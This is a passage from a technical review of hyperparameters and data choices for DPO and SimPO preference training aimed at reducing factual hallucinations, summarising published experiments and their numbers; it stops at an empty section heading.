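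Few projects choose the learning rate by counting false statements. One exception is *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a study of SFT whose researchers chose 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> by weighing how quickly the model learned new facts against how many hallucinations the training induced. Preference training on factual pairs needs the same kind of test, because a rate that corrects the target errors fastest may also create the most new ones.

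### β in DPO

A lower β lets the model move further from its reference before DPO's gradient becomes small. Li and colleagues treat training on a pair as nearly finished when the pair's scaled margin reaches 5, because its weight in the gradient is then about 1% of its starting value. To reach that margin, the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities must grow by about 5/β, which is 500 nats at β = 0.01, 50 at β = 0.1 and 10 at β = 0.5.

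Low values of β give the best scores on chat benchmarks. Qu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B using DPO with five values of β, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.2% at 0.01, 10.4% at 0.05, 8.7% at 0.1, 8.3% at 0.3 and 6.6% at 0.8. The model scored 6.8% after SFT alone, so DPO with the highest β brought no measurable improvement. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results with even lower values.

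Tests of hallucination weakly favour higher values. Lakara and colleagues tried seven values from 0.2 to 0.8 on a 1.5B model and chose 0.5. The source supported 65.1% of statements at 0.5 and 0.8, the highest share, and 63.4% at 0.3, the lowest. This 1.7-point spread has no clear trend and looks like noise, especially as their main results for a model of this size varied by about two points between repetitions. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the best balance of answer quality and hallucination rate between 0.45 and 0.75 for models that read images. Its loss is a variant of DPO with several rejected answers per prompt, so the range may not carry over to the standard loss.

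In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the count from 1,595 to 1,701 and made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. The increase fits the arithmetic above, since a lower β requires a wider gap and so encourages more extreme probabilities. But it was small, only 7% for a fourfold change in β.

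Two other sweeps show why the choice of measure matters. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) reports that β = 0.05 worked best for nursing notes, ahead of 0.01 and 0.1. But it compared them by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, not how many false statements it makes. The three scores, 14.2, 14.0 and 14.1, differed by far less than their standard deviations of almost 3. *Antislop* (2025) reports an attempt to stop Gemma 3 12B from using 1,000 overused expressions. At β = 1.0 the writing lost less than 1% of its quality score, but suppression reached only 74.7%. Lower values of β made the writing markedly worse. A factuality project could face the same trade-off between removing errors and preserving the rest of the model's performance.

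These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A chat model may have to change its whole style to win comparisons, while a mostly faithful summariser needs only small corrections. The searches also covered different ranges. Lakara and colleagues tried no value below 0.2, and the SimPO paper's search for DPO stopped at 0.1. A search aimed at factuality should cover both ranges.

Qu and colleagues also offer a way to make the initial β less critical. Their method adjusts β during training to hold the average scaled margin near a target, typically about 0.4, which keeps a pair's weight near 0.40. Starting from β = 0.8, its win rate was 15.2%, compared with 6.6% for DPO. It still beat DPO by 7.5 points when both started from β = 0.01. The method has so far been tested only on general preferences.

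### β and the target margin in SimPO

SimPO's target is for the chosen answer's average log-probability per token to exceed the rejected answer's by γ/β. Raising β from 2 to 4 without changing γ therefore halves this gap. Developers can study one effect at a time by varying β and the ratio γ/β instead of β and γ.

Meng and colleagues' best ratios ranged from 0.12 to 0.80, and the extremes came from two versions of the same Mistral model, so it is hard to recommend a single default. Li's experiments used a ratio of 5, far above this range. Within the range, a larger γ also raises the weight of a pair whose answers have equal rewards, from 0.57 at γ = 0.3 to 0.83 at γ = 1.6.

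The usual range for β is tentative because the main search tested only 2.0 and 2.5. Meng and colleagues report in a footnote that a much larger value, such as 10, worked better in some settings, including the instruction-tuned Llama.

The γ sweeps by Meng and colleagues and by Çağatan and Akgün measured the quality of chat answers and summaries, so they don't directly show how γ affects false claims. The nearest equivalent is in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), which adds a margin tied to factuality to DPO and tests nine strengths for it.

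### How answer length changes both settings

SimPO divides β by the number of tokens, so the same β means different things for short and long answers. For two answers of equal length |*y*|, the difference between their rewards is β/|*y*| times the gap between their total log-probabilities. Setting this equal to γ gives the gap at which the pair reaches its target:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=\frac{\gamma\,|y|}{\beta}$$

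Under Li and colleagues' rule, SimPO's gradient is nearly zero once the reward difference reaches γ + 5, which corresponds to a gap of (γ + 5)|*y*|/β. The table applies these formulas with β = 2 and γ = 1.

| Answer length in tokens | SimPO's scale per token (β/length) | Gap that reaches the target | Gap at which the push has nearly stopped |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 60 |
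| 200 | 0.01 | 100 | 600 |

DPO with β = 0.1 weights each token's log-probability by 0.1, whatever the answer's length, and its gradient nearly vanishes once the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers has grown by 50. SimPO divides by answer length, so its gradient fades much earlier than DPO's for a pair of 5-token answers and much later for a pair of 200-token answers.

The best β values for chat look very different for SimPO and DPO, but they nearly agree once SimPO's β is divided by response length. At 182 tokens, the average in Li and colleagues' chat data, a SimPO β of 2 amounts to 0.011 per token, close to the 0.01 that worked best for DPO in Qu and colleagues' tests. On 5-token answers, the same SimPO setting would amount to 0.4 per token, 40 times the DPO value. A developer who used both chat settings on short factual questions would therefore be comparing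 a strongly scaled SimPO with a weakly scaled DPO.

Long reports with a single mistake cause a different problem. Suppose two 200-token reports differ only in a one-token dose, and the difference doesn't affect the probabilities of later tokens. The entire gap must then come from that token. To reach the target, the correct dose would have to be e<sup>100</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>43</sup>, times as probable as the wrong one, which is far more than any clinical purpose requires. If the two doses start out equally probable and the correct one becomes a million times as probable as the wrong one, DPO's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.20, but SimPO's falls only from 0.73 to 0.70. SimPO would keep making large updates for a distinction the model had already learned, and those updates could affect other parts of the report.

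This is a calculation, not a measured result, and it doesn't imply that SimPO learns slowly from long reports. The usual optimisers, Adam and AdamW, divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels any scale shared by all pairs. The length factor matters more when a dataset mixes short and long answers, and it still determines when the gradient from a pair shrinks.

One adjustment is to raise β for long answers. At 200 tokens, a β of 20 restores a scale of 0.1 per token and, with γ = 1, lowers the required gap from 100 to 10. Another is to shorten the answers, for example by putting the report up to the relevant sentence in the prompt and training only on that sentence. Both would need testing against error counts, and a β of 20 is far from the values with published results.

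### Epochs and batch size

The number of epochs and the batch size (the number of pairs per update) determine how many updates the model receives. With 5,000 pairs, one epoch contains about 39 updates at a batch size of 128, 156 at 32 and 1,250 at 4. Advice to train for one epoch therefore means little without a batch size.

Li and colleagues found that, when they trained all the weights, the point of collapse depended on the sum of the learning rate over all steps. They used this sum to predict that a new run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it did so by step 250. Their threshold for the sum applies only to their loss, but with other losses too, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps may leave the risk of collapse much the same.

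Training for extra epochs can also make a model overconfident in its wrong answers. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for several epochs with standard DPO and with a version that caps how far the margin can grow. The cap cut confident errors by up to 35%, while scores on general reasoning tests held steady. It is designed to take effect only when training runs longer than usual, which suggests that stopping earlier would avoid some of the same errors.

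Lakara and colleagues nevertheless trained for ten epochs with a batch size of 4, then kept the checkpoint with the best faithfulness on validation data. Selecting a checkpoint this way makes long runs less risky.

### LoRA or full fine-tuning

LoRA may protect a model's existing knowledge better than full fine-tuning, but the direct evidence for a difference in accuracy is weak. Li trained a 3B model on mathematics problems both ways at the same learning rate. With LoRA, SFT scored 18.0% and DPO scored 16.0%. With full fine-tuning, SFT scored 18.4% and DPO scored 14.4%. Two DPO runs with full fine-tuning and different random seeds scored 16.5% and 12.4%, so the DPO difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is well within the noise.

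LoRA seemed to delay SimPO's collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments, but it did not prevent damage. The LoRA run used a learning rate of 10<sup>−5</sup> and the full fine-tuning run used 10<sup>−6</sup>, so the two differed in learning rate as well as in the number of trainable weights. Developers who switch between LoRA and full fine-tuning should search for a new learning rate.

### Model size, training data and the starting checkpoint

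The starting model limits how much preference training can add. Lakara and colleagues tested this on summarisation with four sizes of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model. GPT-4o split each summary into statements and checked them against the source. The table gives the average share of statements that were faithful.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5B | 72% | 73% | 77% |
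| 1.5B | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| 3B | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 7B | 95% | 96% | 96% |

DPO's advantage over SFT shrank from four points on the smallest model to nothing on the two largest. Even the four-point lead is doubtful, because the standard deviation for DPO was also four points and the paper's appendix gives the smallest model 74% before training and 75% after SFT, which would reduce the lead to two points. The judge's completeness score for that model was slightly higher after DPO (2.66 out of 5) than after SFT (2.54), so DPO did not gain its advantage by leaving more out.

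The larger models had little room to improve on short news summaries. A 7B model that makes many errors in a specialist field might still benefit from preference training, as the legal models did. Moving from 0.5B to 3B raised faithfulness by 19 points before any such training, far more than either method added. A team that can afford a larger model should probably try that before tuning β.

How the rejected summaries were made mattered about as much as the loss. Lakara and colleagues replaced names, dates and other details in correct summaries with false ones, and had a language model rewrite sentences with unsupported additions. On the 0.5B model, training on pairs with only false details gave a faithfulness of 71%. Adding one embellished sentence raised it to 77%, but embellishing at least half of the sentences brought it back to 71%. The researchers suspect that heavily altered summaries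 teach the model to prefer a style instead of faithful content. The results also fit the earlier evidence that rejected answers should be neither near-copies of the chosen ones nor obviously bad. However, differences of this size on one small model are only suggestive.

Using more rejected answers per prompt did not help. The 0.5B model scored 77% with one rejected summary for each chosen summary, and between 73% and 74% with three, depending on how the loss combined them. One of the variants with three tripled the number of ordinary pairs, so a larger dataset does not always improve the score.

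The choice between a base and an instruction-tuned checkpoint also matters. On 22,267 factual questions, Huang and colleagues found 97 confident errors from the base version of Mistral 7B and 1,366 from the instruction-tuned version. The chat format explains part of the increase, since the counts were 63 and 864 in a separate test that used plain prompts for both. Most specialist projects start from instruction-tuned models because they already follow directions, but these models may also start with more of the confident errors on which DPO's training signal fades too early.

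### The weight of an NLL term

The weight λ determines how strongly an NLL term raises the chosen answer's probability. A common choice is 1, which Li and colleagues used. Meng and colleagues searched values from 0.1 to 10 for two older losses with a supervised term.

The same λ can have very different effects in different software, because some implementations sum the NLL term over the answer's tokens and others average it. For a 200-token answer with β = 0.1, DPO multiplies each token's gradient by 0.05 at the start of training. With λ = 1, a summed NLL term multiplies it by 1, which is 20 times as much, so the training is close to plain SFT. An averaged term multiplies it by 0.005, a tenth as much as DPO does. Developers should check which version they have before copying a value.

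A large λ also brings back the weaknesses of SFT, because the term it weights raises the probability of every token in the chosen answer, including any false claim not caught during ranking. The term makes most sense when experts have checked the chosen answers, or when errors increase as those answers become less probable during training.

### A tuning procedure

The grid below has nine runs for each loss and is a starting point for a model of about 7B to 9B parameters and a few thousand pairs. It draws on the published values above, but no study has tested the whole grid.

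| Setting | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference settings | β = 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 | β = 2 with γ = 0.4; β = 2 with γ = 1.6; β = 10 with γ = 3 |
| Learning rate, all weights | 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> or 10<sup>−6</sup> | The same |
| Learning rate, LoRA | 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> or 10<sup>−4</sup> | The same |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 |
| Length of training | Up to three epochs, with regular checkpoints | The same |

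If the best run lies at the edge of the grid, developers should extend the search beyond that edge. For answers much shorter or longer than about 200 tokens, they should work out SimPO's scale per token before choosing its β. They can leave adding an NLL term until the basic runs are complete.

At each checkpoint, developers should record the following on held-out questions:

- the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, separately
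- the length of the answers that the model writes and how often it refuses
- the number of false claims and the total number of claims in those answers
- how probable the starting model finds the new answers

The last item takes little compute and can reveal damage that a repetition count misses. When Li and colleagues trained SimPO for three times the normal budget after SFT, the starting model's average loss on the new answers rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats per token, although none of the answers were repetitive or nearly empty. Ranking accuracy is a poor substitute because, across 17 of their runs, the models that ranked held-out pairs best tended to write the answers that an outside reward model scored lowest (rank correlation −0.78).

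The error count used to choose hyperparameters has to include errors that the training pairs don't target. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) used DPO to stop a model from referring to earlier scans that it had invented, and experts reviewed the results on 33 cases. The setting that cut these references the most reduced them from 0.97 per report after SFT to 0.30. But 85% of its reports (about 28) contained a clinically significant error, compared with 61% (about 20) after SFT.

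Before training, the team should decide how much correct information it is willing to lose, such as 5% of the true claims. It should stop training when the number of false claims has not improved for two or three checkpoints, or when the loss of true claims passes that limit, and keep the best earlier checkpoint within the limit. If the probability of the chosen answers falls, the team should inspect the output but not stop automatically, since this displacement can be benign.

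Small differences between runs are a poor basis for choosing hyperparameters. If a model answers 20% of 300 validation questions wrongly, the standard error of that error rate is about 2.3 percentage points. It is therefore worth repeating the best two or three settings for each loss with new random seeds, choosing the one with the lowest average error rate, and only then scoring it on the test questions.

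## Controlled experiments on factuality preference pairs

Training on pairs ranked by accuracy usually makes a model more accurate than SFT does, at least on the kind of task it trained for. The gain depends heavily on where the answers come from. Ranking a model's own answers has mostly worked, but training a model to prefer more accurate outside answers to its own has made some models much worse. Most of the experiments used biographies, short summaries or general knowledge questions. None trained a model with SimPO, so they help show whether DPO improves on SFT, but not whether DPO or SimPO works better.

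### Ranking answers without human labels

Tian and colleagues started this line of work in 2023. Their method needs a list of prompts but no human judgments:

1. A model writes several answers to each prompt. For the medical task, it wrote six answers to each of six questions about 150 common conditions.
2. GPT-3.5 splits every answer into atomic claims.
3. An automatic scorer rates the truthfulness of each claim, and the answer's score is the average.
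4. For every two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the chosen answer.
5. The model goes through SFT on all the answers, then DPO on the pairs.

Six answers make 15 pairs per question, or up to 13,500 pairs for the medical task.

The researchers tried two scorers. FactScore checks each claim against Wikipedia, while the other scorer needs no reference text. Instead, GPT-3.5 turns a claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 7B answers it 20 times. The score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, so if that is "cello", with 14 of the 20, the claim scores 0.7. The method relies on models giving consistent answers about facts they know and varied ones about facts they don't. But the score doesn't depend on whether the most common answer matches the original claim, so a claim that Ma plays the flute would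 also score 0.7.

The SFT model is a good control because it was trained on the same answers as the DPO models, without the ranking. The table gives the average number of claims per medical answer, counting a correct claim only if it was relevant to the question.

| Model and training | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 7B, SFT | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
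| Llama-2 7B, DPO with Wikipedia scores | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
| Llama-2 7B, DPO with confidence scores | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |
| Llama-1 7B, SFT | 10.75 | 6.31 | 63.0% |
| Llama-1 7B, DPO with Wikipedia scores | 10.88 | 4.50 | 70.7% |
| Llama-1 7B, DPO with confidence scores | 12.31 | 6.88 | 64.2% |

With Wikipedia scores, Llama-2 made about half as many false claims and slightly more correct ones, so it did not become more accurate by saying less. Confidence scores were less reliable. They reduced Llama-2's false claims but slightly increased Llama-1's, although they sharply reduced errors in both models' biographies.

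The medical gain was much smaller when training started from a chat model, as it does in most specialist projects. On Llama-2-Chat, training with Wikipedia-based scores lowered false claims per answer from 5.50 to 5.25 and correct claims from 9.63 to 9.38. The paper reports that the share of correct claims rose from 63.6% to 68.2%, but these average counts imply only about 64% after training.

Tian and colleagues also hired people to check answers from Llama-1, although Llama-2 had the best results. The checkers rated 66% of the medical claims correct after SFT and 84% after DPO. For biographies, the figures were 58% and 85%. This is good evidence that the gain was real. However, the checkers compared each answer with a specified Wikipedia article, so they tested agreement with the same source used to rank the training pairs, and no doctor judged whether the remaining errors were dangerous.

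### DPO against several forms of SFT

*Self-Memory Alignment* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) compared DPO with more versions of SFT. It used precise questions with one short answer, such as the year engineers built the first microwave quantum amplifier (1954). Each answer is either right or wrong, so there is no need to split it into claims. GPT-4 wrote about 181,000 Chinese questions from popular encyclopedia entries in 21 fields, including medicine, law and economics. In a sample of 1,000 questions, about 86% were of high quality.

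The researchers had noticed that models often fail to give correct answers they are able to produce. When Baichuan1, a Chinese chat model, answered each question eight times with more random sampling, it produced many correct answers that it had missed in a single, less random try. The researchers therefore sampled eight answers to each training question and had a model compare them with GPT-4's standard answer. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones, making up to eight pairs per question.

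The table gives Baichuan1's accuracy on 3,462 new questions. The AlpacaEval win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. All the training answers came from Baichuan1 itself.

| Training | Correct answers | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| SFT on one correct answer per question | 51.3% | 37.6% |
| SFT on all correct answers | 52.4% | 31.1% |
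| DPO, 24,000 questions | 57.4% | 54.8% |
| DPO, full training set | 58.3% | 64.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| DPO with an added SFT loss | 57.2% | 63.9% |

Every version with DPO beat both versions of SFT. DPO trained on 24,000 questions used less data than SFT trained on one correct answer per question and still did better, so contrasting right answers with wrong ones seems to matter more than adding more right ones. Neither an earlier SFT stage nor an added SFT loss improved on DPO alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these additions have little to correct when the model wrote the training answers itself.

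The effect was smaller on Qwen2 7B, a stronger model. DPO on 24,000 questions raised its accuracy from 56.3% to 58.8%, while SFT on its own correct answers lowered it to 55.4%. The training questions came only from encyclopedia entries with at least half a million views. DPO may help less with obscure drug interactions, because if the model never produces the right answer, there is no correct answer to reinforce.

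### Own answers and outside answers

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found in a pilot experiment on biographies that more accurate training answers do not necessarily produce a more accurate model. Llama-2 7B wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, and another ten with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The researchers trained the model on these biographies in different ways, then tested it by having it write biographies of 183 other people without passages.

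| Llama-2 7B | FactScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before training, with passages | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on answers from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on answers with passages | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on answers from memory, ranked by FactScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring answers with passages to those from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

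SFT on the more accurate biographies produced a slightly less accurate model than SFT on the less accurate ones. DPO that preferred the answers with passages increased false claims to almost 35 per biography. Ranking the model's own answers was the only method that improved on the untrained model, and the gain was modest.

Lin and colleagues think the likely cause is that the passages contained facts the model had not learned. Training the model to reproduce answers drawn from these passages, without seeing them, requires it to state specific details it has not learned, which may teach it to guess.

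*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tests this more directly. The study varied the share of SFT examples that contained new facts, then asked the model questions without giving it any documents. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than examples that matched what it already knew. As it eventually learned the new facts, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

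*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* attributes much of the damage to interference between new facts and similar old ones, so guessing may not be the whole explanation. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same fact about a place with a code name, "Loc_fcfb42", caused no such errors, even with many new facts. If the model had simply learned to guess, the code names should have done similar harm. On this account, a new drug whose name resembles existing ones would be riskier to teach than one with an unusual name.

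Unknown facts also cannot fully explain the worst result in the pilot, because its chosen and rejected answers differed in where they came from as well as in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues isolated this problem with Baichuan1, which answered 48.2% of questions correctly before training:

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Correct after DPO |
|---|---|---:|
| Baichuan1's own | Baichuan1's own | 58.3% |
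| GPT-4's | GPT-4's | 49.1% |
| Baichuan1's, written with the encyclopedia text | Baichuan1's own | 18.2% |
| GPT-4's | Baichuan1's own | 5.4% |

Accuracy fell sharply whenever the two answers came from different sources, even though the chosen answers were generally correct. GPT-4's answers were concise, unlike Baichuan1's, so the model could lower its loss by learning to prefer one style without learning which facts were true. When both answers came from GPT-4, the model could not rely on this difference in style, and accuracy stayed about the same.

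Training on another model's answers is therefore not always harmful. Qwen2 reached 58.2% after training on pairs generated entirely by Baichuan, almost as high as the 58.8% it reached with its own answers. Tian and colleagues got their best results on Llama-2, using training answers generated by Llama-1 7B, a closely related model. Taking both answers in a pair from the same source seems to matter more than using the model being trained as that source. Using the model's own answers has the further advantage of avoiding most facts it has not already learned.

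### Answers written by experts

These results are a problem for specialist projects. A hospital or law firm may want to use excellent answers written by its own staff as the chosen answers. If the rejected answers come from the model, the pairs have the same mismatch that caused the collapse. Expert answers are also likely to contain facts the model does not know, which is part of their value.

Lin and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they trained Llama-2 70B on 3,200 general instructions with human-written answers. Before SFT, the model had a FactScore of 53.1% when given a few example biographies in the prompt. After SFT, the score was 44.7%, and the number of false claims per biography had risen from 13.5 to 26.8. The researchers then replaced the human answers with the model's own for the 1,013 instructions that called for facts. That raised the score to 49.5%, and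 the model followed instructions about as well as before.

They also added 3,315 factuality pairs to about 18,000 ordinary preference pairs for DPO. The final run combined both changes to the data and used 4,211 factuality pairs. It reached a FactScore of 47.9%, compared with 42.3% after ordinary SFT and DPO. The model made 28.5 false claims per biography instead of 35.0, and slightly more correct ones. It was still less accurate than the model before fine-tuning with examples in its prompt, so the method reduced the accuracy lost in training but did not eliminate the loss.

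A safer method is to use expert answers to grade the model's own answers. The model writes several answers to each question, and a checker compares them with the expert's. An answer that agrees with the expert's becomes the chosen one, and an answer that contradicts it becomes the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4's standard answers this way. If none of the model's answers is correct, no pair can be built, and the model probably needs retrieval or further training on that fact.

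When training is meant to teach new facts, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* recommends self-distillation, which limits changes in the model's outputs while it learns. Freezing some of the model's weights can protect its existing knowledge when the model only needs to learn a new task or format.

SFT on unfamiliar material sometimes works. In the Chinese legal experiments by Hu and colleagues, SFT on answers built from real statutes more than tripled the share of correct quotations. One plausible reason is that the same provisions recur across many legal questions, so a model can learn them properly, whereas many details in a biography appear only once. Teams with expert data should therefore test for new errors, including errors about facts the model knew before, instead of assuming that SFT will help or harm.

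### Transfer to other tasks

Training a model to write more accurate biographies does not necessarily make it more accurate on other tasks. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two chat models on biographies with five preference losses, including DPO, and tested them on other tasks. They used about 2,700 pairs per model, ranked by FactScore. The table gives the DPO results, with FactScores in the first two rows and percentages of correct answers in the other two. "Atomic pairs" are an addition described below.

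| Test | Llama-2 7B, before | DPO | DPO with atomic pairs | Llama-3 8B, before | DPO | DPO with atomic pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biographies | 82.1 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 91.9 | 90.7 |
| Open-ended questions | 60.4 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 69.1 | 72.3 | 69.5 |
| Questions with a false premise | 23.0 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 82.9 | 56.0 | 67.3 |
| Short questions about people | 68.1 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 74.3 | 70.2 | 77.3 |

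Ordinary DPO improved biographies by more than five points on both models. It improved open-ended answers by two or three points but made short answers worse by three or four, even though the short-answer questions were also about people. Of the five loss functions, the worst lowered the average score across all four tests by 8.5 points.

The changes were larger for questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he won the 1921 prize. DPO raised accuracy on these questions by 13 points with Llama-2 but lowered it by 27 points with Llama-3. A doctor might ask about a test result that does not exist, so a specialist project should include such questions in its evaluation.

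Yuan, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to "under-alignment", meaning that training changes the model too little outside the training domain. They compared the tokens Llama-2 chose after training with the original model's top-ranked tokens. The number that differed on open-ended questions was less than a third of the number on biographies. Under-alignment fits the small gains on open-ended questions, but not Llama-3's 27-point drop, which must reflect a substantial change in behaviour.

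Their remedy adds atomic pairs, each about a single fact. They extract claims from the biographies and ask the model several times whether each one is true. They drop claims that the model always judges correctly or always judges wrongly. For the rest, the correct verdict becomes the chosen answer and the incorrect verdict the rejected one. Adding about 2,100 such pairs improved the average over the four tests for most of the losses. With DPO, Llama-3's average rose from 72.6 to 76.2, still below the 78.2 it scored before any training.

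Adding more biography pairs did not solve the problem. Llama-2's accuracy on short questions fell sharply, and the other scores soon levelled off. Pairs with the largest difference in FactScore were not the most useful either. Outside biographies, the best group had a difference of 0.1 to 0.2. But in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the average gain kept growing with the number of training questions, though at a slowing rate. Their training questions covered 21 fields, which suggests that variety matters more than the number of pairs.

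Short, precise questions may also transfer better than long answers. Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen2 with the methods of Tian and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues, and neither improved its accuracy on short questions. On Baichuan1, those methods added two and three points, while Zhang and colleagues' own method added nine on the 24,000-question set. The comparison somewhat favours Zhang and colleagues' method because its training questions resemble the test, but the method also raised Baichuan1's scores on the six other benchmarks they used.

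### Correcting ordinary preference data

A team with an existing preference dataset can relabel it for accuracy instead of building a new one. People often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a true one, and ordinary DPO then reinforces the false answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* introduces F-DPO to correct this. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them, a step called label flipping.

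The method also adds a factuality margin to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-\lambda d\big]\Big)\Big]$$

As before, Δ(*y*) is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. After flipping, *d* is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 if both answers have the same label. The positive number λ sets the size of the margin and is separate from the weight of an NLL term. When *d* = 0, the loss is the same as DPO's.

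The recommended λ = 100 is a very large margin. With β at DPO's usual 0.1, a pair that differs in factuality starts with a weight of 0.99995 instead of 0.50. Its weight falls to 0.50 only after the gap between the answers' log-probabilities has grown by 100, when DPO's weight would be almost zero. F-DPO therefore gives these pairs a large weight for much longer, which could in principle cause the damage described earlier. The low learning rate of 1.8 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, combined with low-rank adapters, may have helped prevent it.

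The 45,000 training pairs came from a public preference dataset and from correct answers into which a language model had inserted two or three subtle errors. In 20,000 pairs, only the chosen answer was factual. The researchers trained seven instruction-tuned models and had GPT-4o-mini rate their answers to held-out prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5.

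| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

The paper's headline result is that F-DPO reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 0.424 to 0.084. The starting figure is for the instruction-tuned model before any SFT or DPO on the same data. Standard DPO reduced the rate to 0.302, so F-DPO's changes account for the fall from 0.302 to 0.084. Label flipping alone brought the rate to 0.280 and the margin alone brought it to 0.150, so the margin accounts for most of the improvement over standard DPO.

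Standard DPO increased the hallucination rate on five of the seven models. Preference training on general data can therefore make factual errors more common, even though it improves chat scores. F-DPO beat standard DPO on every model, but it left Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than before training.

A test of Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions includes SFT, which the main comparison omits. The model answered 50.0% correctly before training, 37.1% after SFT, 39.3% after SFT on factual answers only, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This supports preference training over SFT, but the reservations about TruthfulQA in the SimPO results also apply here.

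Qwen3-8B's large gain did not carry over to AlpacaEval, where its hallucination rate was 0.017 before training and rose to 0.030 after F-DPO. Its high initial rate on the held-out prompts therefore depended on those prompts, and perhaps on how the judge scored the answers. In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that agreed to write a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, because the answer promoted illegal acts, and a 9 to one that declined and suggested a lawful alternative. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from refusing harmful requests more often rather than making fewer false statements.

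The researchers also state that their definition of hallucination covers broadly accepted world knowledge and does not explicitly account for legal, medical or time-dependent correctness. F-DPO is reasonable to try on specialist data, but its results are not evidence that it works there. GPT-4o-mini's binary labels would be a particular concern, since an answer that omits an important caveat may be neither clearly factual nor clearly false.

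### Combining imperfect scorers

No automatic scorer is fully reliable, but two that make different mistakes can be used to check each other. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) used this idea to make one-sentence summaries more faithful. For each news article or Reddit post, the model wrote two similar summaries, for example its two most probable ones. One scorer measured how similar each summary was to the source, and the other estimated whether the source entailed it. The researchers kept a pair for DPO only if both scorers rated the same summary higher. This rule removed between 27% and 37% of the 1,000 pairs they generated for each setting.

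The trained models were graded with two other scorers, AlignScore and FactCC. On news articles, AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, a small older model, from 86.1 to 88.7 for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 82.5 to 83.2 for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Only BART's gain is measured against an SFT baseline, because the starting scores for the two newer models are for the models as released, without SFT on the task.

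Requiring the scorers to agree helped most where a single scorer was unreliable. When each pair matched the most probable summary with one from a simpler decoding method, training Llama with the entailment scorer alone lowered AlignScore to 84.3. Using both scorers raised it to 86.3, and dropping the pairs they disagreed on raised it to 87.1. On Reddit posts, however, dropping those pairs slightly lowered the scores of two older models, BART and GPT-J. Filtering removes wrong labels but also leaves less data, so it does not always help.

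When GPT-4o-mini judged overall quality, it preferred the new summaries to the starting model's in only 39% to 51% of comparisons. Its reasons suggest that the new summaries were more abstract and left out details. Ye and colleagues regard some of those details as unnecessary, but in a clinical summary a missing detail could be a drug allergy.

### Training and grading with the same scorer

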